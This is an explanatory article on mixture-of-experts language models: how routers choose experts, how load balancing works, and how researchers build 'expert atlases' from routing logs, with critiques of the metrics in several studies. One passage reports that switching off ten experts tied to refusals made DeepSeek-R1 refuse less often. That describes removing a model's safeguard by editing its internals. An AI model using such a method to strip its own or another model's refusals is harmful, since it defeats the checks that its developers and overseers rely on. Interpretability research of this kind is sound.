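# Expert atlases of mixture-of-experts language models, and whether they explain the models' answers

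## What is a mixture-of-experts model, and what can be recorded inside it?

A mixture-of-experts language model is a text-predicting neural network that runs only a small part of itself on each piece of text. Where an ordinary language model has one large network in each layer, a mixture-of-experts model has many smaller ones, called experts. A small component called the router picks a few experts for each word or fragment of a word. This lets developers build models with far more parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) than any single step of computation uses. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, an open-weight model whose parameters anyone can download, has 2.8 trillion parameters in total, according to its announcement (Kimi, 2026). About 104 billion of them process any one fragment of text, according to its model card.

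The router's choices are discrete, and software can log them. Researchers have collected these logs over many labelled texts and turned them into expert atlases, which are tables or pictures showing which experts run on which kinds of text. Studies published in 2025 and 2026 disagree about whether an atlas explains why a model gives its answers or only records something that accompanies them.

### Tokens, layers and hidden states

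A language model processes text as tokens, each roughly a word or a piece of one. It turns every token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes that vector through a stack of layers that each change it. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b has 24 layers and vectors of 2,880 numbers. A token's vector at a given layer is called its hidden state. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state of the latest token into a probability for every token that could come next. Software draws one token from those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

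Each layer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward network. Deng (2026) explains in *From Mixtral to Kimi K3* that attention lets the tokens exchange information, and the feed-forward network then transforms each token's vector on its own. The network multiplies the vector by large matrices, with a fixed nonlinear function in between, and returns a vector of the original length. The layer normally adds this result to the hidden state, so later layers receive both. Because attention runs first, the hidden state for "bank" already includes information from the surrounding sentence when it reaches the feed-forward network, so it differs between a river bank and a savings bank.

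### The router and the experts

A mixture-of-experts layer keeps the attention part and replaces the feed-forward network with a set of experts. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2017) introduced the modern form of the layer, with up to thousands of experts, inside an older type of language model. Later teams put such layers into the Transformer. *Switch Transformers* (Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer, 2021) simplified the routing by sending each token to a single expert, though most current models select several.

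The layer's computation takes four lines. Write *h* for a token's hidden state, *W* for the router's matrix, which training sets, and *f<sub>j</sub>* for expert number *j*. In the form that Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026), in *What MoE Routing Controls*, give, the layer computes

$$r = Wh$$

$$\mathcal{E} = \text{the } k \text{ experts with the highest scores in } r$$

$$g_j = \frac{e^{r_j}}{\sum_{i \in \mathcal{E}} e^{r_i}} \quad \text{for each } j \in \mathcal{E}$$

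$$y = \sum_{j \in \mathcal{E}} g_j \, f_j(h)$$

The first line gives every expert a score, and the second keeps the *k* highest. The third applies a softmax to those scores to get the gate weights, which are positive and add up to one. The last runs the selected experts on the hidden state and adds up their outputs, each multiplied by its gate weight.

For example, the experts in a layer with four experts and *k* = 2 might have scores of 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −1.0. Only experts 1 and 2 run, because they have the two highest scores. The exponentials of their scores are 7.39 and 2.72, which sum to 10.11, so the gate weights are 7.39/10.11 ≈ 0.73 and 2.72/10.11 ≈ 0.27. The layer's output is 0.73 times the output of expert 1 plus 0.27 times the output of expert 2.

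The gate weights depend only on the gap between the winning scores, so scores of 12.0 and 11.0 would also give 0.73 and 0.27. But the cut-off is sharp. If a slightly different context raised expert 3's score from 0.5 to 1.1, expert 3 would replace expert 2 in the record with a weight of 0.29, even though the hidden state had changed little. Shazeer and colleagues called such jumps "theoretically scary discontinuities" but observed no trouble from them in practice. For anyone building an atlas, they mean that two nearly identical hidden states can leave different records.

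Models differ in the third line. Fedus and colleagues take the softmax over all the experts before selecting. In the worked case, this gives the selected experts weights of about 0.61 and 0.22, which add up to 0.83. Dividing both by 0.83 restores the weights of 0.73 and 0.27. Athmaram and colleagues note that the Qwen model they study rescales its weights this way and that OLMoE, a small open model, does not. The selected experts' weights in OLMoE add up to only about 0.4. Gate weights therefore can't be compared directly between models that rescale and models that don't.

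### How many experts current models have

Most of the counts in the table below come from the developers' own reports: Kimi's model card, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The layer and parameter counts for the gpt-oss models come from *Does the Same Token Mean the Same State?* (2026), a study of routing during reasoning, and the counts for Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B come from *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026).

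| Model | Layers | Routed experts per layer | Selected per token | Parameters, total / active | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 93 | 896 | 16 (1.8%) | 2.8T / 104B | Kimi |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 61 | 384 | 6 (1.6%) | 1.6T / 49B | *DeepSeek-V4* |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 43 | 256 | 6 (2.3%) | 284B / 13B | *DeepSeek-V4* |
| gpt-oss-120b | 36 | 128 | 4 (3.1%) | 117B / 5.1B | *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*; *Does the Same Token Mean the Same State?* |
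| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48 | 128 | 8 (6.3%) | 30.5B / 3.3B | *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* |
| gpt-oss-20b | 24 | 32 | 4 (12.5%) | 21B / 3.6B | *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*; *Does the Same Token Mean the Same State?* |

Researchers also experiment on smaller and older models. Among these, OLMoE selects 8 of 64 experts, DeepSeek-V2-Lite selects 6 of 64, and Qwen1.5-MoE selects 4 of 60 (*Rewiring Experts on the Fly*, 2025).

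Each layer has its own pool of experts. Deng points out that expert 7 in one layer is unrelated to expert 7 in the next, so an atlas of Qwen3-30B-A3B has to distinguish 48 × 128 = 6,144 experts. The number of possible combinations is far larger. Even gpt-oss-20b has 35,960 possible sets of four experts in each layer, and Qwen3-30B-A3B has about 1.4 trillion sets of eight. No collection of texts could fill a table of that size, and any readable atlas has to summarise.

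The first three layers of the DeepSeek-V4 models don't fit the equations. They use hash routing, in which a fixed formula chooses experts from the token's identity number instead of its hidden state. "Bank" therefore goes to the same experts in every sentence, and an atlas of those layers would only list which tokens go to which experts.

### Shared experts

Many models also have one or more shared experts, which process every token regardless of which experts the router selects. The layer's output is then the weighted sum from the fourth equation plus the output of the shared experts. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) describes the purpose of shared experts as providing a consistent baseline capacity. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, traces the idea to DeepSeek's researchers, who wanted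 the shared experts to hold the knowledge that all tokens need, so that the routed experts would not each have to store a copy.

It is unsettled whether shared experts help. Kimi K3 has two and the DeepSeek-V4 models have one, while the survey notes that Qwen3-235B-A22B, a larger relative of the Qwen model in the table, dropped them. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) says that adding a shared expert to Mellum 2 made the model slower and brought no measurable gain in quality at its scale.

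An atlas based on which experts are selected misses the contribution of shared experts. A shared expert runs on every token, so a record of its selection contains no information, but its output is always added to those of the selected experts. This gap may be considerable in Kimi K3. According to *GC-MoE K3* (2026), an engineering study of that model, the routed experts receive a compressed vector of 3,584 numbers, while the two shared experts and the router receive the full vector of 7,168.

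### Load balancing

Without load balancing, a router tends to send most tokens to a few experts. Shazeer and colleagues observed that the experts a router selects most often early on get more training, improve faster, and are then selected even more often, which leaves the rest of the layer largely unused. Uneven use also slows the model down. *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) explains that very large models spread their experts over many devices, and that an even load in each computation step is crucial for efficiency.

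Developers therefore push the router towards even use. The classic method adds a penalty to the quantity that training minimises. In the version by Fedus and colleagues, for *N* experts, the penalty is

$$\alpha \, N \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i P_i$$

where *f<sub>i</sub>* is the fraction of tokens that went to expert *i*, *P<sub>i</sub>* is the average probability that the router gave it, and α sets the strength (0.01 in their experiments). With four experts in perfectly even use, every *f* and *P* equals 1/4 and the expression without α comes to 1. If the router sends every token to one expert with full confidence, it comes to 4.

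A newer method changes the selection directly by giving each expert a bias, which training adjusts to offset uneven load. *Function Over Form* (2026) compares this method with other balancing schemes. The DeepSeek-V4 models combine it with a very weak penalty on imbalance within a single text. Kimi K3 also has such a bias, which affects only the selection. *GC-MoE K3* describes a layer that picks the 16 experts with the highest score plus bias, then computes the gate weights from the scores alone. An expert can therefore be recorded as selected ahead of another with a higher score for that token because it had been underused.

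Balance also limits how neatly experts can specialize by subject. If use were perfectly even, each expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B would process 8/128, or one sixteenth, of all tokens. An expert that handled a subject accounting for one token in a thousand would therefore also have to process a great deal of unrelated material.

The constraint becomes much tighter when developers measure balance over small samples. In *Demons in the Detail*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out that common training software computes the penalty separately on small batches that hold only a handful of texts, often from one field. If all of them are computer code, the penalty pushes the router to spread code over every expert. They trained models with the penalty computed either on these small batches or on the whole training batch, then counted how often each model selected each expert for code, mathematics and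 English literature. The experts' frequencies looked similar across fields and never exceeded 0.15 with small-batch balancing, while many experts passed 0.2 on mathematics with whole-batch balancing.

Prediction improved as well, which suggests that the even spread had been hurting the model. As a check, Qiu and colleagues also computed the balance on random samples from the whole batch, each the size of a small batch. This recovered nearly all of the improvement, so the gain came almost entirely from the variety of the texts rather than their number. The *Sigma-MoE-Tiny Technical Report* (2025) also warns that strict balancing can inhibit specialisation. In *EMO* (2026), where each document was meant to use its own subset of experts, small-batch balancing made training unstable.

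So how clearly an atlas separates experts by type of text depends partly on how the developers computed a penalty. If the atlas shows little separation, that doesn't necessarily mean the model treats code and poetry alike.

### What software can record for each token

For every token and every mixture-of-experts layer, four kinds of record are available to anyone who runs an open-weight model:

- the identity of the selected experts;
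- their gate weights;
- the output vector of each selected expert;
- the hidden state before the router.

A token's routing state consists of the identities of its selected experts and their gate weights. The sequence of identities from the first layer to the last is the token's expert path. In the experiments of *Disagree to Explore, Agree to Commit* (2026), a study of programming agents, the software that ran the models returned an expert number and a gate weight for every token, layer and selection slot, alongside the next-token probabilities. Routing states take little storage. For a 1,000-token response from gpt-oss-20b, they contain 1,000 tokens × 24 layers × 4 slots = 96,000 expert numbers and as many gate weights. The hidden states for the same response contain about 69 million numbers, and the expert outputs contain four times as many.

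The router of gpt-oss-20b reduces the 2,880 numbers in a hidden state to 32 scores, and the routing state reflects only four of them. Many different hidden states therefore share the same routing state. The routing state also doesn't show what the experts computed, since the same expert returns different vectors for different inputs. An atlas usually compresses the record further by adding up each expert's gate weights or selections over a class of texts.

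### Three levels of output

On the other side of the comparison stands the model's output, which one can measure at three levels.

The next-token distribution is the set of probabilities the model gives to every possible next token at one point in a text. A rollout is one complete response, which the software builds by drawing one token after another. The answer distribution is the frequency of each final answer over many rollouts of the same prompt. A change at one of these levels may not produce a change at the next. Athmaram and colleagues therefore measured next-token probabilities and generated text separately, and found that an intervention on routing could make words about money more probable without changing the generated text.

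Suppose someone asks a small model for 17 × 24 and samples 64 rollouts. Forty end in 408, which is correct. Twenty end in 308 because the model split the problem into 340 + 68 and dropped the carry. Four end in 418 because the model took 17 × 4 to be 78. The answer distribution is 62.5%, 31.25% and 6.25%, and the rollouts fall into three answer basins, one for each final answer. These percentages are estimates, and a sample this size can miss rare answers entirely. An answer with a true frequency of 2% would be missing from about a quarter of such samples.

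None of the 64 texts shows the split on its own. The next-token distribution right after the question may not show it either, since all the rollouts might begin with the same few words. In principle the lower level does fix the upper one. The probability of an answer *a* to a prompt *x* is

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_{\text{rollouts } t \text{ ending in } a} \; \prod_{n} p(t_n \mid x, t_1, \dots, t_{n-1})$$

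that is, the product of the next-token probabilities along each possible rollout, summed over all the rollouts that reach the answer. There are far too many possible rollouts to add up, which is why researchers sample.

All 64 rollouts start from the same prompt and so, apart from small numerical differences, from the same routing states. The records of a rollout that ends in 408 and one that ends in 308 can therefore differ only at the tokens the model produced. By the time one rollout contains a wrong digit, the routers are processing different text in the two rollouts, so a difference in expert paths might have produced the wrong digit or might only have followed from it. The central question about expert atlases is whether a map of routing states can explain why the answers to this prompt split 40, 20 and 4, and what would have to change inside the model to produce a different split.

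## How is an expert atlas made?

Researchers must turn the router's log into a map before they can ask whether routing explains why a model's answers differ. They add up each expert's use separately for each kind of text, which gives one table per kind, with a row for each layer and a column for each expert.

### From labelled texts to a table

Expert labels usually name a subject or a language. In *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026) built an atlas of Command A+, an open-weight Cohere model with 32 layers and 128 routed experts per layer. They ran labelled texts through the model and looked for experts tied to mathematics, code, general reasoning, Arabic, Chinese and Spanish.

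Logging requires a small change to the software that runs the model. *Expert Calibration Lens for Pruning Mixture of Experts* (Salim, Wu and colleagues, 2026) attaches a wrapper to each mixture-of-experts layer of gpt-oss-20b. The wrapper copies the router's output without changing the model's computation. It doesn't count the filler tokens that software often adds to short texts so that it can process them alongside longer ones. Full logs are too large to search repeatedly, so Salim and colleagues keep only one sum per text, layer and expert, and the number of tokens. They can then regroup the texts under new labels without running the model again.

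The next step is to add up the routing mass. Write *g<sub>t,l,j</sub>* for the gate weight of expert *j* in layer *l* on token *t*, which is zero if the router did not select that expert. For a class of texts *c*, the expert's mass *m* and its share *s* of the layer's total are

$$m_{l,j}(c) = \sum_{t \in c} g_{t,l,j} \qquad\qquad s_{l,j}(c) = \frac{m_{l,j}(c)}{\sum_i m_{l,i}(c)}$$

Dividing by the total makes classes of different lengths comparable. If a layer used its 128 experts equally, each expert's share would be 0.78%.

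### Lift

A large share doesn't show that an expert has anything to do with the class, because it may be just as busy on everything else. Lift corrects for this:

$$\text{lift}_{l,j}(c) = \frac{s_{l,j}(c)}{s_{l,j}(\text{all texts})}$$

An expert with 3% of a layer's mass on mathematics and 1% overall has a lift of 3. If its overall share were also 3%, its lift would be 1, even though its share on mathematics would be the same.

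The denominator depends on which texts the researcher collected. Suppose the first expert's 1% comes from six classes of equal size. Its share on the five classes other than mathematics must then average 0.6%. If mathematics made up half of the collection, the overall share would rise to 1.8% and the lift would fall to 1.7, with no change in the model. Using six equal classes also caps every lift at 6, because the overall share is always at least a sixth of the share on any one class.

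Lift also tends to rank rarely used experts highly. An expert with only 0.05% of the mass on mathematics has a lift of 5 if it has 0.01% overall. In a small collection, a few stray tokens could produce a lift that high.

### Families and their overlap

Salomone and colleagues defined each expert family as the 16 experts with the highest lift for a class, leaving out the shared expert. To compare two families, one can use the Jaccard overlap, the number of experts in both sets divided by the number in either. The Spanish and Arabic families have two experts in common:

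$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|} = \frac{2}{16 + 16 - 2} = \frac{2}{30} \approx 0.067$$

Chance alone would produce this small overlap, since two random sets of 16 from 128 experts share 16 × 16 / 128 = 2 on average. Larger sets overlap more by chance. If a researcher keeps the top 24 of gpt-oss-20b's 32 experts for each of two kinds of text, random choice would give the two sets 18 experts in common on average, a Jaccard overlap of 0.6.

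Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models*, build the correction into their measure. For two sets of *k* experts out of *N* with *o* in common, they compute

$$\frac{o - k^2/N}{k - k^2/N}$$

which is 1 for identical sets and 0 for the overlap expected by chance. The Spanish and Arabic families score exactly 0.

Salomone and colleagues identify the two common experts only by number, as 30 and 86, and they switch off a family of experts in every layer at once. Each family therefore seems to be one list of expert numbers for the whole model. Since expert numbers don't correspond across layers, a family may combine experts that show a strong preference in a few layers with unrelated experts in all the others.

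The last step is to draw the atlas, usually as a heatmap, a grid of layers and experts in which brighter cells mean more use. Experts are numbered arbitrarily, so two bright cells being side by side doesn't mean the experts are related. Some researchers instead plot each text as a single point, placing texts with similar grids close together.

### Token resonance imaging of DeepSeek-R1

In *Mixture of Tunable Experts*, Dahlke, Klagges and colleagues (2025) mapped DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to write out its reasoning before it answers. The model has 58 mixture-of-experts layers with 256 routed experts each, or 14,848 in total. They named their method functional token resonance imaging, after functional MRI brain scans.

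The basic picture covers one token and has 58 rows of 256 cells, with eight cells lit in each row. Dahlke and colleagues add up the pictures for all the tokens of a prompt, stopping before the model generates its first token.

Dahlke and colleagues took their labels from the model's behaviour. They asked 756 questions of the form "What happened {time} {place}?", with places such as the Berlin Wall, Heathrow and Beijing. R1 refused some, answered others at once, and reasoned at length about the rest. They averaged the maps within each class and subtracted the averages of the other classes. Only a few experts stood out on the map for refusals, above all expert 176 in layer 48. Switching off the ten most distinctive experts made R1 refuse less often.

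Subtraction and lift can rank the same experts differently. An expert that goes from 20 selections per prompt to 24 gains 4 by subtraction, with a ratio of 1.2, while one that goes from 0.1 to 0.5 gains 0.4, with a ratio of 5. A map made by subtraction therefore favours experts that are selected often.

Dahlke and colleagues also plotted every prompt as a point in two dimensions using t-SNE, which is designed to keep similar patterns close together. Refused questions about certain places and events in China formed a clearly separate cluster. Those prompts share place names as well as refusals, so the plot alone doesn't show whether the experts respond to the coming refusal or to the subject of the question.

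### A reasoning-pattern atlas of the same model

Olson and colleagues started from the hidden state instead of from labelled texts. As a case study, they had R1 play 100 steps of a simulated science task in which the player tunes crystals to start a reactor. They recorded 200,000 tokens, each with its hidden state just before the router in layer 7, and trained a sparse autoencoder on them. This second network rewrites a hidden state *x* as a list *z* of 28,672 features and then rebuilds the original from the list:

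$$z = \max(0, W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}) \qquad\qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z$$

Training minimises the rebuilding error plus a penalty on the size of the features, ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁, with λ = 5. The penalty forces most features to zero on any given token, and ideally each remaining feature responds to something people can describe.

The resulting atlas links tokens to features and features to experts. The feature that responded most strongly to "Wait" also responded to "bet", "probably" and "attempt", which Olson and colleagues interpret as a pattern of doubt and double-checking. They then listed the five experts that R1 used most often for each of ten such tokens. Experts 133 and 136 each appear in eight of the ten lists. Without the autoencoder, the experts most often selected for "Wait" and "hypothesis" had seemed to be related to the task's setting, because their top tokens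 included "reactor", "microscope" and "crystal".

These lists are weaker evidence than they seem that experts specialise by thought process. The same "Wait" feature also responded to "3", "output" and "It", which have no obvious link to doubt. More importantly, the lists give each expert's raw frequency, not its lift, which is that frequency divided by the expert's overall share. Expert 136 also appears in all ten lists for an unrelated feature that responds to "UUID", a kind of identification code. The expert may just be one of the busiest in layer 7 on this task, and calculating lift would have tested that.

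### DBES and its metrics

Comparing several models requires measures that don't depend on matching one model's experts to another's. In *DBES*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) recorded five models as they answered questions from nine datasets, on subjects including competition mathematics, medicine, law and programming. They counted how often each expert was selected for the generated tokens, then divided by the layer's total to get each expert's share of the selections.

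Their routing specialisation score measures how far those shares are from even use, averaged over the *L* layers. For *E* experts per layer, it is

$$S_{\text{spec}} = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{l=1}^{L} \sum_{j=1}^{E} s_{l,j} \ln (E \, s_{l,j})$$

The score is 0 when a model uses all its experts evenly and ln 2, or about 0.69, when it uses half of them evenly and never uses the other half. Their domain isolation score is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between a dataset's table and those of the other eight datasets. Cosine similarity is 1 for tables with the same proportions and 0 for tables with no experts in common.

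| Model | Specialisation: medical / legal / general knowledge | Isolation: medical / legal / general knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 0.90 / 0.95 / 0.43 | 0.57 / 0.64 / 0.44 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 1.09 / 0.98 / 0.47 | 0.58 / 0.53 / 0.38 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 0.99 / 0.94 / 0.49 | 0.58 / 0.56 / 0.37 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.47 / 0.41 / 0.15 | 0.39 / 0.38 / 0.26 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.31 / 0.31 / 0.10 | 0.31 / 0.39 / 0.22 |

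The Qwen models use their experts much less evenly than DeepSeek-R1 does, and their tables differ more from one subject to the next. Wang and colleagues infer that Qwen stores knowledge in modules while DeepSeek and GLM spread it out, but differences in load balancing during training could produce the same pattern. They also write that specialisation peaks in the largest Qwen model because of its scale, but in their results the 30-billion-parameter Thinking model scores higher on both medicine and law.

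Some of the other metrics are harder to interpret. Normalised effective rank is meant to show how varied the layers' patterns of use are:

$$R_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\min(L, E)} \cdot \frac{\left(\sum_k \sigma_k\right)^2}{\sum_k \sigma_k^2}$$

where the σ<sub>k</sub> are the singular values of the table of shares, numbers that indicate how many independent patterns the rows contain. Qwen3-235B scores only 0.24 to 0.31, and Wang and colleagues suggest that its experts work in fixed cliques. But the formula divides by the number of layers, which is 94 in this model and 48 in Qwen3-30B. On mathematics, the undivided values are about 26 for the large model and 21 for the small one, so the order reverses. The score also compares column 7 in one layer with column 7 in the next. Renumbering the experts in a single layer would leave the model's behaviour untouched and change its effective rank.

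The routing stiffness score has a more basic problem, which is that it seems to reflect the number of samples more than anything about the model. The score is calculated by multiplying the router's fixed outputs by random plus and minus signs and taking the average, which tends to zero for any router. In the reported check, the score halves whenever the number of samples doubles, from about 0.00004 at 500 samples to 0.00001 at 2,000.

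A simpler measure, N-gram expertise, is more useful to someone reading an atlas. It is the fraction of ten-token windows in which at least one expert stays selected throughout, and it ranges from 0.46% to 0.73% across the five models. A bright cell in a heatmap therefore almost always means that the router selected the expert repeatedly, with gaps, rather than continuously through a passage.

Wang and colleagues also used their metrics to choose experts for further training of Qwen3-30B, and added a training term that encouraged the router to send medical and legal text to those experts. Accuracy in those fields rose from 66% to 94.48%, a gain of 28.5 percentage points, though they report it as a 42.8% absolute gain. The model also trained on about 4.5 billion tokens of text from those fields, which alone could account for much of the improvement.

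### Other public maps and tools

Salomone and colleagues have released the full routing-mass matrix for Command A+ and the family lists, which they fixed before testing the families, so anyone can recompute the lifts or define different families. Their removal tests confirmed only the Arabic family as a selective module. Salim and colleagues offer an interactive page for gpt-oss-20b with three sets of recordings: English web text, multilingual exam questions and Traditional Chinese text.

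In *All GPT-OSS Model (32 Experts)*, Priyanshu and Vijay provide another dataset for gpt-oss-20b. They logged router decisions on evaluation benchmarks to decide which experts to keep in smaller versions of the model. *Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) lists the five most selected experts for each of several types of fact in three older models. In Qwen1.5-MoE, expert 59 of layer 20 is listed for both the capitals and the languages of countries. This is another case in which frequency alone can't distinguish a specialist from an expert that is selected often for many kinds of input.

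Neuronpedia's *gpt-oss-20b* (2025) is a public browser of sparse autoencoder features for that model. It resembles an expert atlas, but it maps the hidden state and doesn't include routing data. *RouterInterp* finds the sparse autoencoder features that best predict each routing decision and turns them into written explanations.

| Source | Model | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Salomone and colleagues | Command A+ | Routing mass by layer and expert, and six expert families |
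| Wang and colleagues | Three Qwen3 models, DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.6 | Selections for generated tokens on nine datasets |
| Salim and colleagues | gpt-oss-20b | Router probabilities for all experts, including unselected ones |
| Priyanshu and Vijay | gpt-oss-20b | Router decisions on evaluation benchmarks |
| *Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts* | Qwen1.5-MoE, OLMoE, Mixtral | Most selected experts for each type of fact |
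| Neuronpedia | gpt-oss-20b | Features of the hidden state |

Visualisers show routing as it happens. Alderson modified llama.cpp, a popular program for running open models, to animate the experts selected for each token above a heatmap that fills in as the text grows. He noticed that about a quarter of the experts stayed idle on any one short prompt, and that a different quarter was idle each time. He warns that the tool, which he wrote with an AI model's help, may contain serious mistakes. Gaps in a map of a single short text also mean little, because some experts would be idle by chance. If a router picked 8 of 128 experts at random for every token, a quarter of them would still be unused after about 21 tokens.

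### Choices that change the picture

The size of the collection may matter less than its contents. Salim and colleagues added texts one pair at a time and found that the list of most-used experts in gpt-oss-20b stopped changing after about 32 to 64 texts. A few dozen texts can therefore give a stable map of one source, but that map may not hold for another.

What one adds up also matters. Take the layer with four experts from earlier, with scores of 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −1.0 and two experts selected. Four reasonable records of that one token are:

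| Record | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selections | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gate weights | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0 | 0 |
| Probabilities over all experts | 0.61 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| Output energy, if expert 2's output is three times as long | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0 | 0 |

Counting selections gives the two selected experts equal credit. Salim and colleagues log the probabilities, which also give credit to experts that narrowly missed selection and contributed nothing to the output. Their optional measure of contribution, output energy, is the squared gate weight times the squared length of the expert's output vector. In this example, it is higher for expert 2 than for expert 1. None of these four quantities measures whether an expert's contribution mattered for the answer.

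Routing also differs between layers. When Olson and colleagues compared word senses in DeepSeek-R1, routing depended most on a word's meaning in the middle layers, so a map of the first few layers, or an average over all layers, would understate the effect. They chose layer 7 for their autoencoder as a compromise between early layers, where expert selection is closely tied to individual tokens, and later layers, where it is more diverse.

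### How averages hide differences

Summing the routing over a whole text discards its order. If one text uses expert A in its first half and expert B in its second, and another text does the reverse, their sums are identical. Sums also hide brief differences. Suppose two 50-token passages have the same routing at 49 tokens and share no experts at the remaining one. With eight experts selected per token, 392 of the 400 selections in each layer match, so the two heatmaps look alike. Comparing the routing token by token would reveal the difference.

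*Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) reports an example from an experimental model with 8,192 experts. The experts chosen for "bank" in "muddy river bank" and "The central bank" had a Jaccard overlap of only 0.143 at the first routing step, the value for two sets of four experts that share one. That is a single pair of phrases, whereas Olson and colleagues compared the same word in about 1,000 pairs of sentences across six models. In every model, overlap was lower when the word had different meanings in the two sentences, but only by a few hundredths on their chance-corrected scale.

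Averaging over pairs of tokens can even hide a trend. *Layer-wise MoE Routing Locality under Shared-Prefix Code Generation* (2026) compares routing in 851 programs that a model wrote from the same opening. Where two programs had the same token, routing overlap fell from about 0.8 in the first layer to about 0.6 in the middle layers. Overlap between different tokens was highest in the middle layers. Most pairs were of different tokens, so the average over all pairs nearly matches the average for those pairs and doesn't show the fall for identical tokens.

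Reading at one position can mislead, because position can influence routing. *On the Spatial Structure of Mixture-of-Experts in Transformers* (Bershatsky, 2025) presents evidence that routers use a token's place in the text as well as its meaning. *What Gets Activated* (2026) divides texts into five equal parts and finds that tokens in the central part are the least likely to activate the experts it identifies as influential. Comparing the third word of one text with the thirtieth of another could therefore show a difference caused by position rather than content. Some studies avoid this by reading at a fixed marker, such as the one that opens the final answer.

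### Prompt tokens or generated tokens

How much a map can explain about a model's answers depends mostly on whether it covers the prompt or the response. The maps by Dahlke and colleagues stop at the end of the prompt, and up to that point all rollouts of a question have the same routing. At most, such a map might help explain why one question gets more varied answers than another, but not why two rollouts of the same question differ.

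Maps of generated tokens can differ between rollouts, but they also include routing that only followed from the text already written. Length limits also distort these maps. Wang and colleagues stopped every response at 1,024 tokens, and a reasoning model can easily generate that many before it reaches an answer. Its map for medicine may then cover the start of its reasoning about medical questions but not its answers.

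## What do the regions of an atlas stand for?

A bright cell on a heatmap shows that an expert was busy on one class of texts, but not what the router responded to in them. Researchers have proposed several answers:

- a broad domain, such as law or Spanish;
- a type of token, such as punctuation or auxiliary verbs;
- a narrow task, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language;
- a bundle of unrelated features that share an expert;
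- nothing definite for a single expert, but something definite for a path through many layers.

### Broad domains

Most atlases use domains as labels, so the obvious reading is that a region stands for a domain. The Arabic family that Salomone and colleagues confirmed in Command A+ fits this reading well. But an expert can have a very high lift for a domain and still run mostly on other text. Suppose that Spanish makes up 1% of the tokens in a collection, and that one expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B runs on every Spanish token. If the model uses its experts evenly, this expert runs on 6.25% of all tokens. Its lift for Spanish is then 16, but only 16% of the tokens it runs on are Spanish.

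In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde make a similar point about other researchers' reports of experts for particular languages, for code and for refusals. They argue that these results show that an expert takes part in a task, not that it does nothing else.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, go further and argue that the same few experts dominate in every domain. They sorted the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, into nine domains and tested OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Their method, CommitteeAudit, ranks the experts in each domain by the average weight the router gives them. An expert becomes a candidate if it ranks among the top *k* in at least eight of the nine domains, where *k* is the number of experts the model selects per token. The method then keeps the candidates that no other candidate beats on both average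 rank and steadiness of rank.

These "standing committees" contain one to five experts per layer. In layer 19 of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, four experts receive 70.5% of the routing mass. The top-*k* lists for any two domains also overlap heavily, with an average Jaccard similarity of about 0.87 in all three models.

However, CommitteeAudit reads the routing only at the last token of each text by default. Multiple-choice prompts often end the same way whatever the subject, for instance with "Answer:". If these prompts ended the same way, the method compared nine domains at a token that had the same function in all of them.

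The concentration figures fit this suspicion. Wang, Xu and colleagues report a Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 to 1, of 0.95 for Qwen3-30B-A3B. If the same eight of its 128 experts ran with equal weight on every question, the coefficient would be 1 − 8/128 ≈ 0.94. By contrast, the DBES recordings of Qwen3-30B-Instruct cover all the generated tokens, and their specialisation score of 0.90 for medicine corresponds to even use of about 52 experts. The two studies used different texts and weighted the experts differently, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that the committees are a feature of a position in the prompt more than of the model as a whole.

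Membership also depends on *k*. When Wang, Xu and colleagues repeated the analysis of OLMoE with *k* = 6 instead of 8, only 39% of the original members remained, and with *k* = 4, 17% did.

They also found that the words "the", "in", "Which" and "Suppose" activate the same committee members across domains, while chemical symbols and financial jargon don't consistently activate any. They conclude that committees handle grammar and reasoning while other experts supply specialist knowledge. But they counted a word as consistent only if it repeatedly activated an expert in at least three domains. A chemical symbol rarely occurs in three domains, so it could hardly have met this criterion.

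### Types of token and word senses

Olson and colleagues write that earlier studies, mostly of models with 8 to 32 experts per layer, found little sign of routing by topic. Routing in those models seemed to depend on the token itself, with some experts specialising in special characters or auxiliary verbs. If routing depended only on the token, a word would go to the same experts whatever it meant.

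In their comparison of word senses, routing changed slightly when a word's meaning changed. They asked each model to define the word as used in the sentence, and started the model's reply with a phrase that repeated the word. This kept the token the same in both cases, so only the context differed.

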